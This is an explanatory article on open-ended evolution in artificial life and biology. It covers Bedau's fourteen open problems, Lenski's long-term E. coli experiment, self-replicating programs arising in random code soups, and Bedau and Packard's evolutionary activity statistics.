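# Open-ended evolution and open-endedness: from Bedau's problem in artificial life to Stanley's argument

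## What is open-ended evolution, and why is it a problem?

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new adaptations, new kinds of entity or new levels of complexity. Life on Earth is the standard example. Researchers have also run evolution inside computers since the 1950s, but these simulations usually produce a burst of change and then a population that varies a little around the same few forms for as long as the program runs. There is no generally accepted explanation for this difference, and researchers still disagree about how to define open-endedness.

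### The parts of an evolving system

Evolution requires only that individuals reproduce, that they differ in ways their offspring inherit, and that some of those differences affect how many offspring they leave. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, uses these conditions to test whether a system can evolve, and drops the further requirement that the system be chemical. A computer program can meet the conditions because none of them requires cells or DNA. Eiben and Smith (2015), in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, quote with approval the philosopher Daniel Dennett's claim that, given variation, heredity and selection, "you must get evolution".

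The genotype is what an individual inherits, such as a sequence of DNA or a string of symbols in a computer's memory. The phenotype is what the genotype produces, such as a body, a behaviour or a design. Mutation changes genotypes, while selection acts on phenotypes. A small change in a genotype may alter the phenotype a great deal or not at all. An adaptation is an inherited trait that spread because it helped its bearers survive or reproduce.

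Engineers borrowed this scheme to search for solutions to problems. An evolutionary algorithm, as Eiben and Smith describe it, starts with a population of candidate solutions, often random ones. The program turns each genotype into a phenotype and scores it with a fitness function, a formula the programmer wrote to measure how good a solution is. It then picks parents, favouring high scorers, and makes offspring through mutation, which changes a few values at random in a copy of one parent, and recombination, which mixes values from two or more. Some of the offspring and parents form the next generation, usually the same size as the last, and the cycle repeats until the programmer's stopping rule ends it. NASA's ST5 spacecraft carried an antenna produced by such an algorithm. The algorithm had tried thousands of shapes, many of which a specialist would have been unlikely to draw.

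In an algorithm of this kind, something outside the population does the copying. Hintze points out that transport planners use evolutionary algorithms to improve bus timetables, but the timetables don't copy themselves. In biology, no formula assigns fitness. An organism that leaves more surviving offspring is fitter in that place and at that time. Some artificial worlds also have no fitness function, and their programs reproduce themselves and compete for memory or processor time.

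An organism's environment consists largely of other organisms. Its niche is how it makes its living: what it eats, where it lives and what eats it. When foxes evolve to run faster, a rabbit's speed protects it less, even if the rabbit hasn't changed, and faster rabbits in turn change which traits help foxes survive. Biologists call this coevolution. Organisms also affect one another's survival indirectly by building dams, shading the ground or enriching the soil, which is called niche construction. An antenna design has no other organisms to adapt to. Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, treats interactions between organisms as the main reason living populations keep facing new selection pressures, and thinks most artificial systems stall partly because their interactions are so limited.

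### Two populations of strings

A toy case shows the stalling. Each member of a population is a string of 20 bits, and its fitness is the number of ones it contains. Of the 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible genotypes, only one has the top score of 20. Random guessing would take about a million tries on average to find it.

Selection gets there much faster. Suppose a single string starts with ten ones, and each try flips one random bit and keeps the change only if the score goes up. With *k* ones in the string, the chance that a flip helps is (20 − *k*)/20, so the average wait for the next improvement is 20/(20 − *k*) tries. The average waits from *k* = 10 to *k* = 19 add up to about 59 tries. The last step takes 20 of them, because only one bit is still wrong. A population does the same thing in parallel, and recombination can speed it up.

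Once a perfect string appears, no further improvement is possible. Mutation continues. If each bit has a 1-in-20 chance of flipping when a perfect string is copied, about 36 per cent of the copies are exact and the other 64 per cent are worse. Selection removes the worse ones each generation, and the best score stays at 20 for ever, even though the population has visited only a tiny part of its million possible genotypes.

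The obvious fix is to remove the ceiling by allowing mutations to add bits as well as flip them, and by making longer strings fitter, so that there is no best string. A mutant with one more bit leaves more offspring, and its extra bit spreads through the population, which makes it a new adaptation in the ordinary sense of the word. This can continue for as long as the computer has memory. The number of possible genotypes doubles with every added bit, and at 300 bits it is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But each adaptation is just another added bit, so someone who has watched the first ten generations will see nothing of a new kind after that.

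At a workshop in York in 2015, Alastair Channon, a computer scientist at Keele University, used the growing strings to warn that an endless supply of new adaptive traits is trivially easy to arrange, so a definition must require something more (Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, 2016, *Open-Ended Evolution*). At the same meeting Emily Dolson, then at Michigan State University, informally defined open-endedness as the ability to "keep doing interesting things", and considered the two halves of the definition separately. The fixed-length strings fail on "keep doing" because their best score rises and then levels off, whereas an open-ended system would need some measure that keeps rising without limit. The growing strings easily meet that requirement but fail on "interesting", which is much harder to define.

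A more elaborate system has the same problem as the second population. In 2019 Hintze published a model in which agents start at the centre of a grid and follow a path encoded in their genes, each of which tells them to turn right, turn left or go forward. An agent earns points for every square it crosses, but earns fewer when more agents cross the same square. The best path therefore depends on what the other agents do, which gives the model a simple form of coevolution. Taylor (2020) reports in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* that the complexity of the genomes, measured by how small a file they compress to, grew exponentially, as did the differences between separate runs. The paths kept changing, but they were all statistically much alike. Hintze held that the model met every requirement for open-ended evolution that earlier authors had proposed, but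 also admitted that the evolved behaviour was underwhelming.

Hintze took this to mean that the field should stop pursuing open-endedness for its own sake and instead work out proper definitions of complexity and diversity, since those are what people find exciting in evolved creatures. Taylor disputed that the model met the requirements and also objected to the advice, because building a system that reaches impressive complexity is a different goal from building one that keeps innovating. The second goal gave rise to the field, since Tierra, a well-known world of self-copying programs from the early 1990s, produced complex and varied creatures early in a run and then nothing significantly new. Taylor is surely right that the goals differ, but Hintze's grid is still a difficult case for any definition of open-endedness based on the continued increase of a single measure.

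### The comparison with life

Biological evolution has been running for about 4 billion years. One estimate, extrapolated from how species numbers grow with community size, puts the number of living microbial species alone at around 10<sup>12</sup>. This variety also differs in kind from that of the strings. Molecules formed cells, cells formed many-celled organisms, and organisms form ecosystems, so evolution has repeatedly produced new kinds of things on which it can act. Biologists who study innovation distinguish improvements in performance, which make an organism better at its existing way of life, from innovations that open a new niche and so make room for many more species. Every gain in both populations of strings is an improvement in performance, because a string can do better only by having more ones or more length.

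Most scientists infer that the history of life is open-ended, according to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019). The physical, chemical and biological mechanisms that produced novelty in the past are still operating, as far as anyone knows, so novelty should continue. Laboratory evidence supports this inference on a small scale. In the long-running *E. coli* experiment by Richard Lenski and his colleagues, the curve that best fits the rise in fitness has no upper limit, according to Taylor and colleagues. A rising curve alone would not distinguish the bacteria from the growing strings. The better evidence is that a drastically new phenotype appeared during the experiment, different enough to amount to a new species.

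Biologists have said little about open-endedness under that name. Guillaume Beslon, another speaker at York, observed that nearly all the literature on it comes from artificial life, and that the mathematical models of evolutionary biology have concentrated on stable states. Selection is often a stabilising force because it removes most of the variants that mutation produces, which is how the perfect 20-bit string keeps its place. The standard ingredients therefore explain both why populations adapt and why they stop. Taylor says the one lesson of 60 years of digital evolution is that variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction are not enough to keep producing new and surprising organisms. In 2015, Taylor wrote that no artificial world had yet been so interesting that its maker could not bear to switch it off.

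Most evolutionary algorithms are not designed for open-endedness. They are designed to converge, which is useful to an engineer who wants an antenna. But Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Lisa Soros noted in their 2017 essay *Open-endedness* that even algorithms meant to diverge creatively soon exhaust the possibilities in their search space. In 2019, Packard and colleagues judged that artificial life models still could not reach the degree of open-endedness seen in biology. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025), a study of an artificial world in which lifelike patterns glide and change shape, repeated that most artificial systems fall short of biology's unbounded innovation.

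### Life as it could be

The field that took up the problem, artificial life, got its name from the computer scientist Christopher Langton. His introduction to the proceedings of a 1987 workshop at Los Alamos became its manifesto. Langton's *A New Definition of Artificial Life* repeats the introduction's definition of the field as the study of "man-made systems that exhibit behaviors characteristic of natural living systems". The case for building such systems is that biology has only one example of life to study. All known life shares a common ancestry and a carbon chemistry, so biologists can't tell by inspection which of its features are necessary for any life and which are accidents of Earth's history. Alien life is unlikely to become available for study, so Langton proposed making new examples. Biologists could then compare known life with other possible kinds, a wider subject that he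 called "life-as-it-could-be".

The approach had a precedent in the 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann learned something about life in general by asking what a machine would need to reproduce. He imagined a machine floating on a pond full of spare parts, able to build any machine whose description it was given. Given its own description, it would build a copy of itself, but the copy would have no description and so could not reproduce. Von Neumann solved this by having the machine use the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as data to copy and attach to the offspring. Langton remarks in *Artificial Life* that biologists later found that cells use DNA in these same two ways.

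Artificial life now includes work in software, in robots and other hardware, and in biochemistry, which practitioners call soft, hard and wet artificial life. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) proposes a fourth category for collectives of interacting language-model agents. Most work on open-ended evolution has been in software. The topic suits the field, since Langton distinguished artificial life from artificial intelligence partly by its focus on a system's continuing behaviour more than on any solution it reaches.

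The phrase "open-ended evolution" was in use by the early 1990s, and Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, list several incompatible definitions proposed since. A loose definition, from Taylor and colleagues, is that an evolving system is open-ended if it can continually produce novel organisms and does not settle into a nearly stable state beyond which nothing fundamentally new occurs. Some researchers add that the most complex organisms, or the ecosystem as a whole, must become more complex over time. The York report also uses "on-going" rather than "perpetual" to describe novelty, which is sensible because no process in a finite world lasts forever.

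The idea isn't restricted to organisms. Inventions lead to further inventions, and sciences raise new questions as they answer old ones, without genes and often with people guiding the process. Packard and colleagues therefore widened the subject from open-ended evolution to open-endedness, meaning the same continuing productivity in any process, Darwinian or not. Machine learning researchers have adopted the wider notion. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) starts from the intuition that an open-ended system endlessly produces novel and interesting artifacts, so it again relies on the troublesome word "interesting".

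### Bedau's question and Stanley's

Mark Bedau, a philosopher at Reed College, worked with the physicist Norman Packard to devise early methods for measuring evolution in artificial worlds. He was also the first author of *Open Problems in Artificial Life* (Bedau, McCaskill and colleagues, 2000), which lists fourteen grand challenges. The sixth is to determine what is inevitable in the open-ended evolution of life. The list grew out of a conference where, according to Standish's *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (2002), the possibility of building a system with open-ended evolution was by far the biggest issue. Kenneth Stanley is a computer scientist who came to the subject from evolutionary algorithms. In his essay *Why Open-Endedness Matters* (2019), he asks whether open-endedness can be made into an algorithm and argues that the attempt deserves a place beside artificial intelligence among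 the great challenges of computing. Although Bedau wants to understand life and Stanley wants to create a process as inventive as evolution on a computer, they have worked together, including on the 2019 overview.

Both projects need to settle which novelties are interesting enough to count, and who judges, since a growing string produces new adaptations without end. Both also need a way to measure open-endedness in data from a run or from the fossil record, so that a claim of success rests on more than one observer's impression. Participants at York disagreed about what causes open-endedness. Some suspected that existing artificial worlds might need only more time and space, while others were convinced that an essential mechanism was missing. If one is missing, there is also the question of whether anyone can build a system that has it.

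## What did Bedau and his colleagues ask artificial life to find out?

Bedau and eight co-authors drew up their fourteen problems after a round table at the Seventh International Conference on Artificial Life in 2000. The panellists, including all nine of them, presented challenges from a larger list they had suggested together, and many delegates added more. The conference organisers then restructured and extended the material. Bedau and his colleagues modelled their list on David Hilbert's, which guided mathematicians for much of the twentieth century. Hilbert could state his problems exactly, but they admitted that they often couldn't say precisely what would count as progress on theirs. They sorted the problems under three questions.

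How does life arise from the nonliving?

1. Make a simple molecular organism in the laboratory.
2. Achieve the transition to life in a simulated chemistry.
3. Determine whether fundamentally new forms of living organisation can exist.
4. Simulate a single-celled organism over its whole life cycle.
5. Explain how rules and symbols arise from physical dynamics in living systems.

What can living systems become, and what limits them?

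6. Find out what is inevitable in life's open-ended evolution.
7. Find the minimal conditions for evolving general response systems from specific ones.
8. Create a formal framework for building hierarchies at all scales.
9. Determine how far one can predict the evolutionary effects of manipulating organisms and ecosystems.
10. Develop a theory of how evolving systems process, transmit and generate information.

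What connects life with mind, machines and culture?

11. Show intelligence and mind emerging in an artificial system that is alive.
12. Assess how machines will affect the next major transition in life's evolution.
13. Model the interplay between cultural and biological evolution quantitatively.
14. Establish ethical principles for artificial life.

Bedau and his colleagues left the question of what life is off their list because several of the problems already presuppose an answer. They thought significant progress on at least the first ten problems was possible within a decade. They regarded the last four as areas of investigation, since questions about mind and culture are not entirely scientific.

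### What is inevitable in evolution?

In Problem 6, Bedau and his colleagues assumed that life's evolution is open-ended. They asked which features any such process would have, and which depend on the materials or on accidents of history. They wanted to know what all evolutionary processes, or at least broad classes of them, have in common. They compared this with universality in statistical mechanics, where some large-scale behaviour is the same whatever the microscopic details. They also asked whether some evolutionary processes have fundamentally more potential than others.

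Bedau and his colleagues gave one reason to expect the material not to matter much. If living things differ from non-living things mainly in how they are organised, and selection on them comes mainly from other organisms, the main features of biology should be much the same in carbon or in silicon. Either assumption could be wrong, and the one about selection fails for the many artificial worlds whose creatures barely interact.

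Computers seem a good place to test this, because an experimenter can change the physics of a simulated world and run it again. The paper's key challenge is to determine whether digital systems based on symbolic logic have the same potential for innovation as physical ones. But a fair comparison needs digital evolution at its best, and many researchers in 2000 believed it was far from that. Bedau and his colleagues therefore set a preliminary challenge of unlocking the full potential of evolution in digital media. Bedau and Packard had set a similar challenge in 1998, when they asked the field to build a system with unbounded evolutionary dynamics. One convincing success would show that digital evolution can match life, but a failure may only mean that somebody designed the program badly.

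The replay question comes from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined rewinding the tape of life and playing it again. He thought any replay would follow a path "radically different from the road actually taken", as quoted in *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*. Bedau and his colleagues posed a narrow version in which the planet and its chemistry are identical the second time. They were confident that the timing of many innovations would vary enormously, but left open whether the eventual organisms and ecosystems would differ in character.

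Nature provides a few partial replays of evolution, such as *Anolis* lizards, which have diversified repeatedly on separate Caribbean islands. But the lizards' ancestors were already vertebrates, so these cases can't show whether evolution had to produce vertebrates. Bedau and colleagues hoped to combine several kinds of test. Chemists could build alternatives to DNA, engineers could build evolving systems from unfamiliar parts, and biologists could run replicate populations of microbes. For longer periods, they saw simulation as the only option.

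Part of the argument about contingency is over what the word means. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* distinguishes two meanings. A contingent event may be an unlikely one, or it may be one that depends on an earlier event and is quite likely once that event has happened. An evolving population's history matters only if events are contingent in the second sense, and biologists can test for this by going back to different points in that history.

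### Lenski's twelve populations

Richard Lenski began such an experiment on 24 February 1988 with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Each day a researcher moves 0.1 millilitres of each culture into 9.9 millilitres of fresh medium containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, or about 6.6 doublings, before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations the team freezes samples, and the bacteria in them survive. The team can later thaw an ancestor to compete against its descendants, or restart evolution from an earlier point.

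The team measures fitness by growing an evolved population and a reference strain in the same flask and dividing one growth rate by the other. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, compared two formulas for fitness *w* after *t* generations, both fitted to the first 50,000 generations:

- a hyperbola, *w* = 1 + 0.7007*t*/(*t* + 4431), which levels off at about 1.70;
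- a power law, *w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)<sup>0.0950</sup>, which has no upper limit.

The two curves look similar for a long time, but by 60,000 generations the power law predicts a fitness of 1.72, which is above the hyperbola's upper limit. More than 1,100 new competitions, using nine of the populations, tested the two curves. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000 the bacteria's fitness rose by 5.1 per cent, compared with the 3.9 per cent predicted by the power law and the 1.3 per cent predicted by the hyperbola.

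So adaptation continued for 60,000 generations in a constant environment. This doesn't show that it can continue for ever, and Lenski and colleagues themselves added "or at least for a long time". Under the power law, fitness grows so slowly in later generations that the curve is hard to distinguish from one approaching a very distant limit. Once *t* is large, each tenfold increase in time multiplies fitness by only about 1.24, and at a million generations the formula gives a fitness of about 2.25. According to the team, growth slows because a beneficial mutation usually helps less in bacteria that are already fitter, and because lineages carrying different beneficial mutations compete with one another.

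The upward trend doesn't depend on how the team measured fitness. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, found the same trend when they recalculated fitness per daily growth cycle instead of per generation. But the two measures ranked the twelve populations differently at almost every time point and gave different results for which was fittest overall. *The stagnation paradox* points out that higher fitness in competition doesn't mean that a strain grows faster on its own, and that the evolved populations produced fewer cells than the ancestor when grown separately. The curve measures success against a rival, which need not involve any increase in complexity.

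The experiment's drastically new phenotype appeared in 2003, after about 31,000 generations. The medium had always contained citrate to help the cells obtain iron. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, but bacteria in one flask evolved the ability to do so. According to Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, the descendants of these bacteria came to dominate the population and then diversified in the new niche. Thirty years into the experiment, no other population had evolved this ability.

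The bacteria that used citrate also changed the environment for those that could not. The non-users survived on glucose and on molecules that the citrate users released, and the two types lived together for more than 10,000 generations before the non-users died out. To find out why, Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, restarted the population from frozen samples. The non-users survived in every replay, so competition had not made their extinction inevitable, and a chance disturbance in the laboratory is a more likely cause.

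In 2008, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported an earlier set of replays, in which bacteria restarted from later samples were more likely to evolve citrate use again than bacteria from earlier ones. They inferred that some earlier mutation had made this more likely, which is contingency in the sense of dependence on history.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, reject this reading. Citrate users appeared within 12 to 100 generations when they gave *E. coli* nothing but citrate to eat, and within a week or two in a version of Lenski's protocol with weekly transfers. The genetic changes were of the same type as in Lenski's flask. The cells duplicated the gene for a citrate transporter, and a rearrangement then placed it beside a switch that works when oxygen is present. Minnich and Hovde blame the long wait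 in Lenski's experiment on weak, intermittent selection and on his choice of strain. The transporter expels a useful molecule such as succinate for every citrate it takes in. The K-12 strain they used can recover the succinate, but Lenski's B strain has a broken gene and needed a further mutation to do so.

These experiments show that citrate use isn't intrinsically hard to evolve, which weakens any claim that the event was a marvel. But they don't rule out contingency. Later samples did better in the replays than early ones, and if the bacteria had merely been waiting for a rare mutation, the early samples should have done just as well. The broken gene is also an accident of history, and it made the difference between evolving citrate use in two weeks and in fifteen years.

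The experiment is still running. It restarted in Michigan at 82,000 generations in September 2025 after three years in Texas, according to the Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *LTEE Updates* (2025), and the team froze the 82,500-generation samples that November. A recent change in colony color suggests that selection is still at work. Lenski had marked half the founders with a harmless mutation that turns colonies white instead of red on a test plate. At 80,000 generations one red colony appeared in a white population, at 80,500 about half were red, and at 80,767 all of them were. Sequencing ruled out contamination and showed that the marker mutation had reversed exactly. Since the marker has no effect on fitness in the flasks, the reversal must have spread alongside mutations that improved fitness.

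Two other studies from 2026 also found both repetition and accident in evolution. Regoes (2026), in *Full-length genomes evolve in parallel in a long-term evolution experiment*, followed four populations of a virus that infects bacteria for 412 generations. The populations mostly ended up with different mixtures of genotypes, but the same complete genome evolved in more than one population more often than expected by chance. For each of three regulatory proteins, Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026), in *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, measured how strongly 30,000 DNA sequences switched on a gene. They found thousands of local peaks, which are sequences where any single mutation weakens this effect, and the same starting sequence could lead to many of them. Strong peaks were rare, but small beneficial steps reached them more often than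 expected by chance.

For problem 6, the evidence favours a mixed answer. Fitness rose in all twelve of Lenski's populations, but the one drastic innovation appeared in only one of them. These experiments replay evolution over decades with a few kinds of microbe, however, and nobody can replay the origin of animals. Researchers have made little progress on what must happen over billions of years.

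### Replicating programs from random code

Lenski's bacteria and Tierra's hand-written ancestor could both reproduce from the start. Problem 2 requires researchers to begin earlier, with a simulated chemistry in which objects collide and form new objects under a simple rule, and to produce life from it. There had been partial successes. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), the computer scientist John Koza found self-replicating programs through random search.

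Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) reported a more striking case in *Computational Life*. Their main system is a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, which move pointers, copy or change a byte, or make a loop. The simulator has no fitness function. It picks two programs at random, joins them end to end, runs the result for a limited number of steps, and cuts it back into two programs. Because code and data share the same string, a program can overwrite itself or its partner.

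The soup is nearly all noise at first, but in some runs a program appears that copies itself over whatever it is joined to, and its copies soon fill the soup. Such a takeover happened within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. Luck at the start can't explain most of these, since only 3 of 1,000 short runs of 128 rounds produced a takeover. When the researchers planted one working replicator, 22 per cent of short runs produced one. Mutation wasn't necessary, because replicators still took over in about half the runs with no mutation and a fixed schedule of pairings. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

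Some of the same researchers have since revised that conclusion. The 2024 experiments detected replicators only after they had taken over. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a test that recognises a single replicator, then counted how many programs each method went through before finding one.

| How new programs arise | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
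| Running programs in pairs | 5 million |
| Drawing whole programs at random, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Drawing whole programs at random, half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| Mutating 1 byte in 100 each round, all bytes equally likely | 440 million |
| Mutating 1 byte in 100 each round, half the new bytes instructions | 4.1 million |

Random mutation therefore finds replicators at least as fast as interaction does, provided that instructions are common enough. When all bytes were equally likely, mutation was almost ninety times slower than interaction. But making half the bytes instructions is a simple adjustment, and Knierim and colleagues reasonably conclude that running programs in pairs is not an unusually powerful way to search. Interaction is still essential once a replicator appears, because replicators can spread only by overwriting other programs.

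The behaviour of replicators after they appear bears on problem 6. In soups that run the instructions of the Z80, a real processor from the 1970s, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues often saw one kind of replicator displace another. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, studied this succession in 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes each. They divided the programs among 32 niches and gave each niche a polynomial to calculate. A correct program always got a chance to interact with another program, unless the experimenters penalised it for the steps it used, while an incorrect program got a chance 30 per cent of the time. The system itself never copied any programs.

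The first replicators used their entire length to copy themselves, leaving no room for arithmetic, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. A more compact type then replaced them. It copied a whole block of memory with a single instruction, which left most of the program free. The order was the same on average over 100 runs from different random starts. When the researchers removed that instruction and its close relatives, another compact type evolved that copied one byte at a time in a loop, but it displaced the long replicators within ten million rounds only when there were tasks to solve. Bedau and colleagues had this sort of experiment in mind, in which the same history is run again under altered physics. Compact replication evolved again, but how it worked depended on the instructions available.

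In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw no replicators arise even after billions of executions. The shortest replicator they could write by hand was 60 bytes long. None arose either in a modified version of the language that allowed a 25-byte replicator. They suspect that the length of the shortest replicator largely determines whether one will arise, but they have no general theory of which languages allow replicators to arise.

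These experiments are a real advance on problem 2, but they don't solve it by a standard set before they were run. Bedau and colleagues wrote in 2000 that self-replicating programs arising from random machine code would fall short unless the organisms' internal organisation, and the boundaries between them and their surroundings, arose from the activity of simpler parts and were maintained by it. In the soup, the simulator sets where every program begins and ends. A program doesn't build its boundary, can't lose it, and relies on a processor that it does nothing to maintain. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also ran experiments on one long tape with no divisions, and replicators arose there too. Those come closer to the standard, but they are stretches of code that copy themselves, with nothing separating an inside from an outside.

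Problem 1, the laboratory version, requires making the missing parts with real chemistry. Steen Rasmussen, one of Bedau's co-authors, has worked for years on protocells, minimal molecular machines with genes, a metabolism and a container. Taylor and colleagues reported in 2016 that nobody had made a complete one. Simulations suggested that a protocell of Rasmussen's design would improve its metabolic rate and then stop evolving, as other artificial life systems have.

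### Symbols, hierarchies and minds

Several of the other problems each cover part of open-ended evolution. Problem 5 concerns where genes and rules come from. Most theories of evolution begin with symbols, such as the letters of DNA, and rules for copying them. Bedau and colleagues wanted a theory in which physical dynamics produce the symbols and evolution can then add new ones. The random soups don't help, because a programmer fixed the meaning of every byte. At York in 2015, Packard described work on how stable, information-carrying units might form when a system alternates between unstable and settling behaviour. This was an attempt to understand the transition from physical dynamics to symbols, and it had not yet reproduced that transition.

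Problem 7 is about how organisms come to cope with situations their ancestors never met. A bacterial enzyme that cuts up foreign DNA has a narrow job, whereas an immune system can make antibodies against almost any invader, and a brain is more general still. Bedau and colleagues suspected that a general system is worth having only when the environment varies enough. Cicala and colleagues found a small example of a specific response. When programs were penalized for each step of a calculation, they evolved to behave differently while being tested and while interacting, which saved steps. Problem 7 is about getting from there to anything like an immune system, and it remains open.

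Problem 8 is about levels of organisation. Each level, such as the cell or the body, has properties that its parts lack. Bedau and colleagues wanted a formal way to describe such hierarchies and to explain how they form, whether by parts assembling themselves or by evolution. Rasmussen has produced several levels in simulation by making the lowest-level parts more complicated, but he warned at York that adding complexity without care tends to produce "black tar". There is still no framework that works at all scales.

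Every part of problem 10 concerns information, which organisms inherit, pick up from their surroundings and process to survive. The hardest part to explain is how evolution generates new information. A theory would have to measure complexity and explain why it seems to increase, while allowing for coevolution. Researchers now have several ways to measure evolution in data, but no agreed theory of this kind.

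The problems about mind and machines extend open-ended evolution beyond biology. Problem 11 is to show intelligence emerging in an artificial living system, starting from increasingly impoverished conditions. Bedau and colleagues thought consciousness would be the hardest aspect of mind to detect and flexible, adaptive behaviour the easiest. Flexible behaviour is now common in AI systems, but they don't answer problem 11 because they acquired it by training on what people wrote, without a population of artificial organisms having to evolve it.

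They have arguably done more to make problem 12 urgent. A major transition is a change, such as the origin of many-celled life or of language, after which evolution can act on a new kind of thing. Bedau and colleagues expected that machines might eventually reproduce and evolve on their own and so become the main participants in the next transition. They also thought machines might play a supporting role, as infrastructure that alters the speed or direction of change. This supporting role is more plausibly happening already, but forecasting where it leads would require a theory of major transitions, and in 2000 there was little consensus on one.

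## How can unbounded evolution be detected in data?

To compare an artificial world with life, researchers need a measurement that works on both. In *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, Bedau and Packard (1992) proposed looking for new genes that a population keeps and continues to use. Measuring sustained change alone would not be enough, because a turbulent fluid changes constantly without evolving, and a genome can accumulate junk DNA for generations with no effect on the organisms that carry it.

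They developed the idea using simulated bugs that search a grid for food. Each bug has a table of 1,024 genes, one for every pattern of food it can sense nearby, and each gene determines how the bug moves when it senses that pattern. Moving uses up food, so a gene that bugs keep using for many generations must bring in more food than it uses, or its carriers would have died out. An observer can therefore infer that the gene is an adaptation without knowing how it helps.

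### Counting how long components last

Most later researchers have built on a simpler version from Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, in which mere existence stands in for use. The researcher begins by choosing the components to track, which might be genes, whole genotypes or taxonomic families. Each component *i* gets a counter, *a<sub>i</sub>*(*t*), which goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists and reads zero once it is extinct. Four statistics follow from the counters:

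- Diversity, *D*(*t*), is the number of components present at time *t*.
- Total cumulative activity, *A*<sub>cum</sub>(*t*) = Σ *a<sub>i</sub>*(*t*), is the sum of their counters.
- Mean cumulative activity, *A*<sub>cum</sub>(*t*)/*D*(*t*), is the average counter.
- New activity, *A*<sub>new</sub>(*t*) = (1/*D*(*t*)) Σ *a<sub>i</sub>*(*t*), adds up only the counters that lie in a window from *a*<sub>0</sub> to *a*<sub>1</sub>, then divides by diversity.

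Suppose that at time 10, three components have existed for 10, 7 and 2 steps. Diversity is 3, total activity is 19 and mean activity is 19/3, or 6.33. If the window runs from 2 to 3, only the youngest component falls inside it, so new activity is 2/3, or 0.67. After two more steps with no births or deaths, the counters are at 12, 9 and 4. Total activity has risen to 25 and mean activity to 8.33, but new activity has dropped to zero because the youngest component has left the window.

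A population that has stopped producing innovations can thus keep accumulating activity for as long as its members survive. A test for open-ended evolution needs to measure both the extent of evolutionary activity (how much adaptive structure a system holds) and its intensity (how fast new structure arrives). Rechtsteiner and Bedau (1999) draw this distinction in *A Generic Neutral Model for Quantitative Comparison of Genotypic Evolutionary Activity*.

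### The neutral shadow

A component can also persist through luck. To measure how much persistence luck alone would produce, Bedau, Snyder and Packard ran a control beside each simulation, called a neutral shadow. Whenever a creature is born in the real run, a randomly chosen shadow creature reproduces, and whenever one dies, a randomly chosen shadow creature dies too. The mutation rate is the same in both. Shadow creatures have no location, eat nothing and never meet, so no genotype can outlast another by being better adapted.

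The shadow also sets the window for new activity. Short-lived genotypes make up a larger share of the activity counts in the shadow than in the real run, and long-lived ones a smaller share. Where the two distributions cross, a count is equally likely to have come from either, and the window is a narrow band around that point. In one run of the world they studied most closely, the distributions crossed at 210,000 time steps and the window was 170,000 to 250,000. They then subtracted the shadow's mean activity and new activity from the real run's and treated only the surplus as adaptive.

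Rechtsteiner and Bedau checked that this surplus behaved as expected in two simple worlds of food-seeking bugs. Without selection, the mean age of a genotype was inversely proportional to the mutation rate, as the theory of neutral evolution predicts. With selection, genotypes lasted longer, and their mean age fell more steeply as the mutation rate rose. Where the food lay along a single line, mean age was roughly proportional to the mutation rate to the power −2.2, so doubling the rate cut it to about a fifth. Rechtsteiner and Bedau also pointed out that shadows tailored to different worlds are hard to compare, so they built a generic shadow from a few numbers, such as population size and mutation rate. It closely matched the tailored ones.

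### Three classes of evolution

With these statistics, Bedau and colleagues sorted evolving systems into three classes.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive evolution | bounded | zero | zero |
| 2: bounded adaptive evolution | bounded | positive | bounded |
| 3: unbounded adaptive evolution | unbounded | positive | bounded |

Total activity is diversity multiplied by mean activity, so in class 3 total activity grows because the number of components keeps increasing. Bedau later added an "uncreative" class, in which activity grows forever but nothing new appears, so some papers refer to the original class 3 as class 4.

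Here, a quantity *f*(*t*) is "unbounded" if the highest value it has reached so far, divided by *t*, tends to a limit above zero as *t* goes to infinity, so its record must keep growing at least in proportion to time. This is stricter than the everyday meaning. Something that grows as the square root of time counts as bounded, even though it will eventually pass any ceiling. The fitness of Lenski's bacteria also counts as bounded, even under the power law that has no upper limit. A quantity is "positive" if its average over the whole run tends to a limit above zero.

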